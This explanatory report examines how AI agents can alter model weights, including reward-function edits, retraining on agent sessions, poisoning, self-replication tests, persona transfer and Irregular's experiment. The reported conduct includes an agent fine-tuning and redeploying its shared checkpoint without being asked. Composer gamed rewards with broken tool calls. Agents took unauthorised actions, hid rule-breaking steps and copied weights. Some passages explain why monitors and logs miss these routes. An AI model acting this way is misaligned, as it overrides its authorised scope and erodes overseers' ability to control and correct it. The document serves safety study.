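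Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs to see what had gone wrong. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats rather than trying another approach. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents completed the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but this happened only once, with a bug in the scaffold that the researchers fixed.

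The researchers repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw similar failures, except that this agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. The evidence is thin because the study covered only two questions and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

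These results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. Claude did best at Anthropic when people had decided in advance what the goal was and how to score it, whereas Kirgis and colleagues deliberately chose questions without a score. They say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling things up, finding what breaks and fixing it.

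The engineering result matters more for escalation than the rejected papers do, because an agent doesn't need good research taste to change a reward function, a grader or the rule that selects checkpoints. An agent with poor judgement might be more dangerous in this role, since it could make an edit that works as software but trains a worse model.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, in sharp contrast to BaitBench. Their agents dropped appealing claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught all five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misrepresented results. The agents had no planted shortcut to take and no single number to raise, which probably explains much of the difference. They still weren't entirely safe to leave alone, since one saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository.

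### Why authorised work and escalation can look the same

The bug-fixing agent can shape its successor without any permission to access weights, just as it could change its own model through the cleaning tool. It edits the reward function, the training job runs that function, and the company promotes the new checkpoint. Comparing the agent's weights from day to day wouldn't reveal this either.

Suppose an engineer asks the agent to make the reward function faster. The function runs 400 tests on each bug fix that the new model attempts. The agent notices that most bad fixes fail early, so it changes the function to stop after 50 tests. The function now runs eight times faster on attempts that pass, and the repository's unit tests still succeed. The engineer approves the edit. Over the following weeks, the new model learns to write fixes that pass the first 50 tests, whether or not they would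 pass the rest.

The company's records contain the engineer's request, the edit under the agent's account, the successful unit tests, the approval and the training job. The entries would be the same if the agent had found a harmless way to speed up the function, or if it had weakened the tests on purpose. An investigator could tell whether the edit was harmless only by reading it, and even then couldn't tell whether a harmful edit was a mistake or deliberate.

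Whether an edit counts as escalation depends on what the agent had permission to change. Karpathy's agents were allowed to change anything in the training script, so no edit to that script could be escalation. If an agent told only to correct a log message made the same edit to a company's training script, that would be escalation. Because the two edits could be identical, telling them apart requires a record of what each agent was allowed to do, and in many companies that record exists only as a sentence in a ticket or a chat message.

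When agents write most of the code, an agent's edit to the pipeline is no longer a warning sign. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents make 1,000 edits to a company's training code each week, and five of them go beyond what anyone authorised. An alarm for every agent edit would be right 0.5% of the time. A better alarm that caught 90% of the unauthorised edits and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would flag about 24 edits a week, of which four or five would be unauthorised. An engineer would still have to read all 24 and know what each agent had been asked to do.

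## Changing future weights through training data

An agent can affect later weights without access to the training system, because its work may become training data. AI companies can collect agents' sessions, code and published text, filter them, and train later models on what remains. A scaffold edit that changes what the agent produces can therefore also change what the next model learns.

### From a scaffold edit to a habit in the weights

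Suppose the bug-fixing agent edits its instruction file to leave out explanations and save tokens, which makes its sessions shorter. The company keeps the sessions that ended in an accepted patch and fine-tunes the next checkpoint on them. The new model may then explain less in every agent that uses it, including agents that never had the instruction, and deleting the instruction would no longer remove the habit.

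This version is unintended, since the agent was only trying to save tokens. In a deliberate version, an agent that knows about the fine-tuning would write its sessions partly to shape the next model, for instance by expressing the same preference in the comments of every patch. This is harder because the agent would have to guess which sessions will pass the filter and behave consistently across sessions that share no memory, although a notes file in its scaffold could help it stay consistent.

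Some researchers use the effect on purpose. In *Harness-S* (2026), when the basic system fails a task, other scaffolds from a fixed pool attempt it, and training transfers the behaviours that worked into a single model. *HELIX* (2026) describes HarnessX, a system that adapts the scaffold and trains the model in one loop.

*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) edits a scaffold partly to get better training data from it. The scaffold is a text that assigns roles to several agents and specifies what information they pass to each other. An agent attempts a task with the current text, and a language model compares the result with the previous attempt. Another model then rewrites the text using the history of these comparisons.

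On 30 invented machine-learning research tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed two rounds of scaffold edits to beat the same model at its maximum reasoning effort, winning 20 of 30 comparisons. With Opus 4.8, the edited scaffold beat the most expensive setting at 60% lower cost. But Lee and colleagues didn't train a model on the sessions and leave that to future work. They also judged the scaffold by its final results, and a session with a better result isn't necessarily better to learn from. If the judging model scored confident reports too highly, the edits would favour such reports, and training could then pass that preference into the weights.

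### Products that retrain on live use

How soon a scaffold edit reaches the weights depends on how often the company retrains the model. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains Composer, one of its coding models, several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

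In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor reports an even shorter cycle for Tab, its autocomplete model, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next training step.

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward gaming. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. The team noticed the change in behavior through monitoring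 and altered the reward.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the first trick, but it needn't have planned it. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure −1. On a task where the model succeeds 20% of the time, a real attempt earns $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average, while a discarded call effectively earns 0. Training would favour broken calls on such tasks even if the first few were accidents. On a task with an 80% success rate, a real attempt earns 0.6 on average, so the model would keep trying. A habit can therefore enter the weights through live sessions without the agent intending it or anyone asking for it.

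They also argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users notice when the work is bad. That seems right for faults that show up quickly. But Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a weakened test or a subtle security hole might take months to cause trouble.

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for personal agents. The agents run on users' own devices and call a model on a training server. A separate judging model scores each step by what happened next, such as a user's complaint or a passing test, and turns any useful correction into a hint for training. The server updates the agents' model while it continues to answer requests. In the main experiment, the server took a training step after every 16 samples.

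The server accepts data from any agent that sends requests with a valid key. Users can change an agent's tools, or replace its whole scaffold, without reconfiguring the server. An agent could therefore edit its own scaffold, and so change the training data, without the people who run the server knowing.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on three users (a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher) simulated by a second language model. When the users shared one model with 4 billion weights, it adapted to their preferences after about 10 sessions on average. The preferences were simple, such as the teacher's wish for comments with phrases like "well done!". When each user had their own model, adaptation took 15.0 sessions, compared with 15.1 for two memory systems that did not change the weights. Retraining the weights was therefore clearly faster only when the users shared a model, and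 in that case each user's sessions also change the model for the others.

The reported training problem is runaway answer length rather than reward gaming. In one tool-use experiment, answers kept growing until half hit the length limit. Capping the size of the training signal reduced that share to a fifth.

### SEAL, a model that writes its own training data

In these products, the company's software determines how a session becomes a training example. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had the model write the examples itself. Their system, SEAL, has two nested loops.

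In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which in the main experiment is a list of things the passage implies. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model on this text:

$$\theta' = \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, \mathrm{SE})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the current weights, SE for the self-edit and SFT for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given text. The updated copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy is the reward for the self-edit.

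The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the software tests each one three times and keeps the best one per passage. The software then fine-tunes the model on these 50 self-edits, which makes it more likely to write similar ones. One round takes about six hours on two H100s because the software has to fine-tune and test 750 copies of the model.

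After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on new passages. They trained it either on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
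| The passage and its own notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The small model's notes ended up slightly more useful than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Changing the prompt helped even more. When the researchers asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, accuracy on single passages was 49.4% before any outer-loop training and 55.6% after it. Rewording that one instruction is a scaffold-level change, and even without outer-loop training it added almost ten points to what the weights retained.

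In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could find such an instruction itself by letting Qwen3-8B design its own instructions and training settings. Its best result was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the rewriting prompt, and its designs quickly became similar to one another.

SEAL's other main result is a 72.5% success rate on abstract puzzles, up from 20% before the outer loop. The model chose how to transform the example puzzles and which training settings to use. The 72.5% figure comes from 40 self-edits on eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right training. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

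Zweiger and colleagues also applied self-edits one after another and found that accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it didn't collapse. Through similar forgetting, later training may weaken a habit that the model learned from an agent's sessions, but training on those sessions may also weaken something the developers trained into the model deliberately.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

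A company may not be able to catch unwanted traits by reading the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models. A "teacher" model received a prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, then continued sequences of three-digit numbers. The software discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. A "student", which started as the same model but never saw the prompt, trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's. In one setup, the rate at which it named wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

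In this experiment, the teacher's weights never changed and its trait came entirely from its prompt. A scaffold edit therefore changed another model's weights through data in which a reader would find no sign of the trait. The effect generally requires the teacher and student to share a base model, as they would if a company made each checkpoint by further training the previous one.

Nief and colleagues, however, conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. The effect was strongest at an intermediate adapter rank that varied by animal, and it vanished when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. Llama 3.1 showed no effect. The effect also depended on the prompt. When they trained the student with Qwen's standard system prompt and tested it without one, the wolf rate was only 12.9%.

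This is only partly reassuring. The original experiments also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether adapters explain those results. Matching prompts may also be common in practice, because a company often uses the same system prompt for the sessions it collects and the model it later serves. With a ChatGPT system prompt in both training and testing, the wolf rate reached 97.9%. So far, these replications cover harmless preferences such as animals, trees and bands, which are little evidence of whether an agent's working habits would spread the same way.

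### How many documents it takes

An agent's sessions may be a tiny part of a large model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether deliberate attacks can affect a model through a similarly small part of its data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

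The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Success depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a trigger made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

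A busy coding agent could produce 250 sessions in a day, but the result doesn't directly apply to those sessions. The researchers placed the documents in the data themselves, so the documents didn't have to pass a filter. Every document also taught the same simple response to the same rare phrase, and the clean data contained little about that phrase. An ordinary habit, such as leaving out explanations, concerns situations that thousands of other sessions also cover. Most of those would teach the opposite, so the share of the data probably does matter for such habits.

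### Filtering and mixing

A filter works best against faults it can detect, such as failed patches or abusive language. It can also strengthen the route by accident. Suppose sessions with the agent's edited scaffold make up 20% of the total and succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 40% of the time. If the company keeps only successful sessions, the edited scaffold's share of the training data becomes

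$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 27\%$$

This reinforces every habit in those sessions, whether or not it contributed to the success. Someone reading the sessions would catch some bad habits, but not a trait hidden in numbers. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which a more technical filter stopped subliminal learning by excluding from training the tokens on which the teacher's and student's predictions differed.

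Mixing in other data dilutes ordinary habits. If one session in ten leaves out explanations, a model that simply imitates its data will leave them out about a tenth of the time. Reinforcement learning gives weaker protection because it increases any behavior that earns more reward, however rare it was at the start, which is how Composer's broken tool calls spread.

Souly and colleagues found that mixing in extra clean data hardly helped against a behaviour tied to a rare trigger. Further training on clean data alone weakened one such behaviour, but slowly, over more than a thousand training steps. A product that retrains its model on its own sessions may never get that much clean data, because a model that has picked up a habit also produces the next batch of sessions.

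## Copying weights or switching to another model

An agent can also end up running on different weights without anyone training or editing them. It can change a setting so that its scaffold calls another existing model, or copy a checkpoint to another machine and run it there.

### A one-line change of model

A scaffold usually names its model in a settings file. Suppose the bug-fixing company's server offers several checkpoints, and the agent's settings name the largest. When asked to cut costs, the agent changes that line to name a smaller one. Its next session runs on different weights, although no weights file has changed.

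If the agent can reach checkpoints $\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(n)}$ and its scaffold $C$ selects number $m(C)$, then the weights it runs on are

$$W(t) = \theta^{(m(C(t)))}$$

Each $\theta^{(i)}$ can stay frozen while $W$ changes, so comparing checkpoints would again not detect the change. The company would have to record which model answered each call.

An agent that switches to another model by editing one line of its scaffold has, in effect, changed its weights. The edit needs no dataset or training job, and restoring the line undoes it. But it can change behaviour more than fine-tuning does, because it replaces everything the old model had learned, including any safety training. Tests of the scaffold with the old model may not predict how it will behave with the new one.

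*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much difference switching models can make. The researchers ran three releases of Claude Opus in the same scaffold and had each try to get a working copy of an open-weight model onto a second machine. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Opus 4 succeeded in 6%, Opus 4.5 in 16% and Opus 4.6 in 81%. A company that had judged this scaffold safe with Opus 4 would have had to judge it again after switching to a later release, even if it changed only the model name.

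The agent can switch only to existing models that its credentials or hardware let it run. It can add to its options by downloading an open-weight checkpoint, as Kimi K2.5 did in *PostTrainBench* when its own training failed. The new model also has to work with the old prompts and tools. If it can't use the agent's editing tool, the agent may be unable to switch back.

### Four stages of copying

In the second route, the agent copies its weights to another machine, and it may have an innocent reason for doing so. For example, the bug-fixing agent might copy its checkpoint to a test server to reproduce a crash. If the test server has no rule against fine-tuning, the approvals that cover the original would not cover the copy.

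| Stage | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Download a public file | Gain read access inside the provider's systems |
| Obtain compute | Find or rent a machine with enough GPU memory | The same, probably with many more GPUs |
| Install and run | Use public software and instructions | May need the provider's own software |
| Persist | Keep paying, repair faults and avoid being shut down | The same, with a provider that wants its model back |

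Open and closed models differ most at the first stage, because a customer's agent has no access to a closed model's weights file. The model can't supply the weights either, since a language model normally can't read its own weights (Hintze, 2026, *Self-Replicating Language Models*).

When an agent works inside an AI company, the weights, the GPUs and the serving software may all be on the same network. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in such an environment, according to an Albanian summary, *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*. The summary also lists payment and identity checks as obstacles to renting servers elsewhere.

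### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built *RepliBench*, a benchmark for these stages with 86 tasks in 20 families. The five models in the original study could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up agents that would keep running. The study concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication.

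AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks results on 11 of the 20 task families over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

Replicating requires an agent to complete every stage, so a 60% score on separate tasks doesn't mean a 60% chance of replicating. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, and one attempt at each, its chance of completing all four would be $0.6^4$, or about 13%. A real agent could try again after a failure, but it would also have to stay unnoticed throughout. AISI ran the tests in a sandbox and, where possible, used simulated payment processors and cloud providers. It judged that the models were unlikely to succeed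 in real conditions, and it had seen no spontaneous attempts. A model that fails these simplified tasks presumably can't replicate itself in real conditions, but passing them all wouldn't establish that it could.

### Later tests of the whole sequence

Other researchers have tested the stages together. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) covers thirty models, each in a scaffold that let it use a command line. Air and colleagues report that one of these models, which has 32 billion weights, replicated in 70% of trials when it already had access to the second machine.

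Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research required their agents to gain that access too. They gave the target machines a deliberate weakness and no defences, and told the agents to copy a model onto them. The counts for Claude show where the later releases improved.

| Number of runs that | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went ahead without a refusal | 36 | 37 | 36 |
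| Found the model files | 35 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the weights | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started a server | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Produced a copy that answered requests | 2 | 6 | 29 |

Almost every run found the files. The gains were in copying and installation, and installation was one of the weak points in AISI's 2025 results.

Claude and the other closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight Alibaba model, instead. The 81% therefore measures skill at installing another developer's model, which is easy to miss in press accounts of models "copying themselves". In some runs the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from the public site Hugging Face instead of copying them. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often.

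Qwen3.5-122B copied itself in 19% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33%. Counting refusals as failures lowers these figures to 7% and 27%. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to a new machine, and each copy made the next, reaching three new machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had supplied the machines and told each copy where to find the next one. They then ended the experiment, so it provides no evidence about whether the copies could have kept themselves running for weeks.

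In October 2026 Anthropic published tests on household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with under 30 billion weights could do the individual steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic predicted that small models would complete it on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. This forecast is extrapolated from simplified tests and applies to poorly secured devices, not company servers.

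### File size and network monitoring

Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 GB, so copying it would take about 16 minutes over a 1 gigabit per second connection and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. The receiving machine needs two H100s, which Air and colleagues price at $5 to $8 an hour, or roughly $3,600 to $5,800 for a 30-day month. To keep the copy running, either someone has to pay that bill every month or the copy has to run on a machine whose owner doesn't notice the extra work.

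Providers rarely disclose the size of closed models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would be about eight times the size of Qwen3.5-122B and would need at least thirteen 80 GB GPUs just to hold the weights.

In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly says that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable. He also calls the test environments "soft jelly". Hintze agrees that the size of current models would make covert spread easy to detect.

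Air and colleagues are less confident that a transfer would be noticed. AI companies move large model files all the time, so one more transfer may not stand out, and the agents in their tests used several transfer methods. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. But that median covers all kinds of intrusion, most of which presumably don't involve moving 119 GB.

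Monitoring has worked in at least one real case. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The agents weren't copying weights, which would have produced far more traffic than most misbehaviour does. But the incident had begun before AISI discovered it, and securing a network doesn't recover a copy of the weights that has already left.

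### Moving a persona without moving its weights

File size matters much less if what persists is a pattern of behaviour. The persona self-replication experiment tested whether a persona, a character that a model adopts, could direct its own transfer to other models through commercial fine-tuning services.

The persona came from a prompt on Reddit that told the model it was an awakened being whose purpose was "becoming". Many users had grown attached to personas like this on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they pasted the prompts into other models, the resulting personas usually didn't closely match the originals.

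The researchers first created the parent model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 224 conversations so that it readily took on the persona. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, explain fine-tuning to the persona and ask it what a successor should keep. Claude turned the answers into specifications, including ten topics, ten essential behaviours and eight things to avoid. It then played the user in 50 new conversations with the persona. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on those 50 conversations alone, and later did the same with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

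The first of two measures of fidelity was the model's preference for the persona. With no persona prompt, the model rated seven descriptions of its identity from −2 to 2. Its preference was its rating for the persona's description minus its average rating for the other six.

| Model | Preference for the persona |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | −1.08 |
| Parent | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o trained on the 50 conversations | 1.38 |
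| Original Llama | 0.25 |
| Llama trained on the 50 conversations | 0.42 |

The new GPT-4o preferred the persona more strongly than its parent did, but Llama barely changed.

In the second test, the parent ran with the persona prompt and had to pick its own answer from a pair on each of 50 questions. It was right 58% of the time when the other answer came from the new GPT-4o with the same prompt, a result statistically consistent with guessing. It was right 52% of the time when the other answer came from the fine-tuned Llama with the prompt.

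These results are weaker than they sound. With only 50 questions, 58% is consistent with a true rate of about 70%, which would mean the parent could often recognise itself. The researchers had also rewritten the judge's instructions after an earlier version favoured exaggerated imitations. When the new GPT-4o ran without the persona prompt, the parent could tell the two apart 98% of the time. The parent could even distinguish itself from its own weights running without the prompt 96% of the time, so much of the recognisable character was in the prompt rather than the weights. The reported comparisons don't include an unmodified Llama with the prompt, which might have done just as well.

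The researchers chose the persona, prepared weights that favoured it, paid for the fine-tuning and ran every job. Claude wrote the specifications and half of each conversation. The persona supplied only its preferences and its side of the dialogue, so "self-replication" overstates its role. The tests covered how a model talks about itself, which is probably easier to transfer than a goal or a working habit.

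The experiment still shows that a behaviour can outlast the model it came from. No weights left OpenAI, and only the text of 50 conversations, or 600 messages, reached Llama. Even at 300 words a message, that text would be about one megabyte, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the size of Qwen3.5-122B. A network monitor looking for large transfers would not flag it, and deleting the parent's weights would not affect the new models.

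Skills are much harder to move this way. Hintze trained new models from scratch on text produced by Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model. After 2 billion tokens, which took about two days on one high-end GPU, the new model had recovered only about a third of Qwen3-0.6B's lead over random guessing on seven benchmarks. But it had learned to reproduce, almost perfectly, one short program that appeared repeatedly in its training data. A persona is more like that program than like general knowledge. If it moves to a weaker model, it has only that model's abilities.

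### Why copying is not self-improvement

An exact copy of a model is no better than the original. Hintze argues that a model that copies its weights file replicates but can't evolve without variation. When he let very small models copy and randomly mutate their own weights, the populations broke down, stopped mutating, or adapted a little and then stopped improving.

A copy can still remove obstacles to improvement. The 9-billion-parameter model that Fan and colleagues tested ruined itself with a bad edit, but an agent with a spare copy can discard a failed edit and try again. With copies on several machines, it can also test several edits at once. An agent with a copy of a closed model outside the provider's systems could fine-tune or directly edit it without the provider's consent, and the provider's logs and usage limits would no longer apply.

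Copying can also turn permission to read a file into something close to permission to change it. Suppose the bug-fixing agent may read its checkpoint but not write to it. The agent copies the file into its own folder. In the take-grant model, whoever creates an object may have any rights over it, so the agent can edit the copy. It then changes its model setting to point to the copy. If the server accepts the new location, the agent's next session runs on the weights it edited, while the protected checkpoint remains unchanged.

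## Whether agents take these routes without being told to

The agents in *PostTrainBench* trained models, and the agents at Palisade Research installed models on new machines, but in both cases researchers had asked them to. Such experiments measure capability, which is how often an agent succeeds when it tries. They are a poor way to estimate tendency, which is how often an agent tries when nobody has asked.

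For a single task, the chance that an agent changes weights uninvited is

$$P(\text{change}) = P(\text{open}) \times P(\text{try} \mid \text{open}) \times P(\text{succeed} \mid \text{open, try})$$

How often an agent changes the weights without being told to depends on whether the route is open, how often the agent tries, and how often it succeeds. The route is open if the agent can reach the weights, the training tools and a way to deploy the result. Tendency is how often the agent tries, and capability tests estimate how often it succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agent A completes 90% of the training jobs it starts, but starts one without being told to only once in 1,000 tasks. Agent B completes only 30%, but starts one in every 50 tasks. If the route is always open to both, then over 2,000 tasks A changes the weights about twice and B 12 times, even though B is much worse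 at training models.

Agents can also become more likely to take these routes as they become more able to. An agent that doesn't know how to fine-tune a model is unlikely to think of fine-tuning as a way to fix a problem.

Developers keep extending what agents can do under instruction. Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI* reports that Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more powerful model. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 ideas and found a training method that used around 2,400 examples and brought the early version much closer to the finished Opus on ten behaviour problems. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* describes a similar project in which M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds improving a model's coding performance. Its developer, MiniMax,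 reports a 30% gain on internal tests. Both companies chose the goal and supplied the computers, so neither result shows whether an agent would start such a project without being told to.

Monitoring in Anthropic's project found cheating in 39 of 1,601 research runs (2.4%), including attempts to game the tests and to hide steps that broke the rules. The true rate could be higher, since monitoring may miss some cases. The rate also covers only cheating on an assigned project, which could be much more or less common than training a model without being asked.

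In AISI's cyber test, agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that the runs covered seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, so the 8% average may be a poor guide to any particular model.

### Irregular's experiment

The most direct evidence about weights comes from Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published on 16 September 2026. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built a system with two instances of an open-weight model, both loaded from the same checkpoint. One powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, identifies the model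 as Qwen.

The application translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. For example, a user could ask for a new column containing the rating minus 1.09, and the application was supposed to return:

`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

The language was fictional, so the model was unlikely to have learned it. The application scored 0% on a set of kelp queries that Irregular held back for testing, which made any later improvement easy to measure.

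Irregular told the coding agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The request didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, local tests, training tools, the weights and the deployment path. An engineer with the same access could have tried several repairs:

| Possible repair | What it changes | What uses the change afterwards |
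|---|---|---|
| Add the rules of kelp and some examples to the application's prompt | Text | The application |
| Write a program that corrects malformed queries | Application code | The application |
| Train an adapter and load it only for the application | A small set of added weights | The application |
| Fine-tune the shared model and replace it | The checkpoint | The application, the coding agent and anything else that loads the checkpoint |

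The agent chose the last kind of repair. It traced the wrong queries to the shared model, trained that model on kelp and put the new version in the original's place. Future instances of the coding agent would run on weights that the agent had trained, although Irregular had asked only for correct queries.

Irregular calls this *agentic self-modification*, which it defines as an agent changing the deployed model without explicit instructions to train, update weights or deploy a new model. The definition doesn't require the agent to know that it runs on the model it changes. It covers both an agent that sets out to alter itself and one that retrains an application's model without noticing that the application and the agent share a checkpoint.

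The agent's choice depended strongly on its capabilities and environment. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when Irregular provided a clear fix at the application level. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the repository suggested training. Agents completed the full update less reliably than they proposed it. Irregular's summary gives no rates, so it supports claims about what makes agents more likely to propose fine-tuning, but not estimates of how often they do.

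It makes sense that agents would propose the update more reliably than they complete it. An agent can propose fine-tuning once it works out that the model lacks knowledge of kelp, but to complete the update it also has to train and deploy a working checkpoint. Agents have been getting better at training models, as the later *PostTrainBench* scores suggest, so the gap may well shrink even if they propose training no more often. Until then, a botched update could damage the agent that would have to repair the update.

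### What else the training changed

Irregular also examined what the new model had learned besides kelp. In one test, the training data exposed the model to planted private values. The updated model could reproduce some of them without access to the original source; Collins reports three of six. This shows that the leak can happen, but six values are too few for a reliable rate, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

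Suppose the agent at the bug-fixing company builds its training set from the logs of failed requests, which only three engineers can open, and one request contains a customer's account number. Once the model has learned the number, anyone who can send the model a message might be able to extract it, even without access to the logs. Deleting the logs wouldn't remove the number from the weights.

Irregular showed that an agent's update could have another side effect, removing a refusal behaviour that the model had previously learned. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had similarly found that training a chat model further on ordinary, harmless data could weaken its refusals of harmful requests. A set of kelp examples gives the model practice at answering and none at refusing, so nothing in the training preserves the old behaviour.

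The agent could easily miss both side effects because they don't show up in the score it is trying to raise. A model that has memorised an account number can still write perfect kelp. Someone would have to test specifically for leaked information and lost refusals, and a maintenance ticket about wrong queries gives no reason to do that.

Both changes reached every service and coding agent that loaded the shared model's checkpoint. If a third service at the same company used that checkpoint to answer customers' questions, it too would get the memorised values and lose the refusal the next time its server loaded the file. The team running it might not know that another team had a problem with kelp.

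An adapter that the server loaded only for the query application would have limited both effects to that application. So the damage spread because the agent chose to train and because of where it put the result.

### Objections to the experiment

Irregular gave the agent the weights, the training tools and the deployment path, which in effect set the first factor in the formula to 1. At many companies, different teams control these things, and an agent that maintains an application may have no access to any of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the whole route is open in practice.

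The tools may also have acted as a hint. An engineer who finds training scripts next to an application will probably assume that the team sometimes retrains its model, and an agent could draw the same conclusion. Irregular found that capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or repository suggested it, which partly answers this objection. But these were only proposals, which a person could reject.

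The choice of kelp probably made fine-tuning more attractive than usual, because the model had never learned the language and the agent was right to identify the model as the problem. In ordinary maintenance, wrong answers often come from a bad prompt or a bug in the code. The situation is still plausible, since many companies have internal query languages and file formats that no public model has learned.

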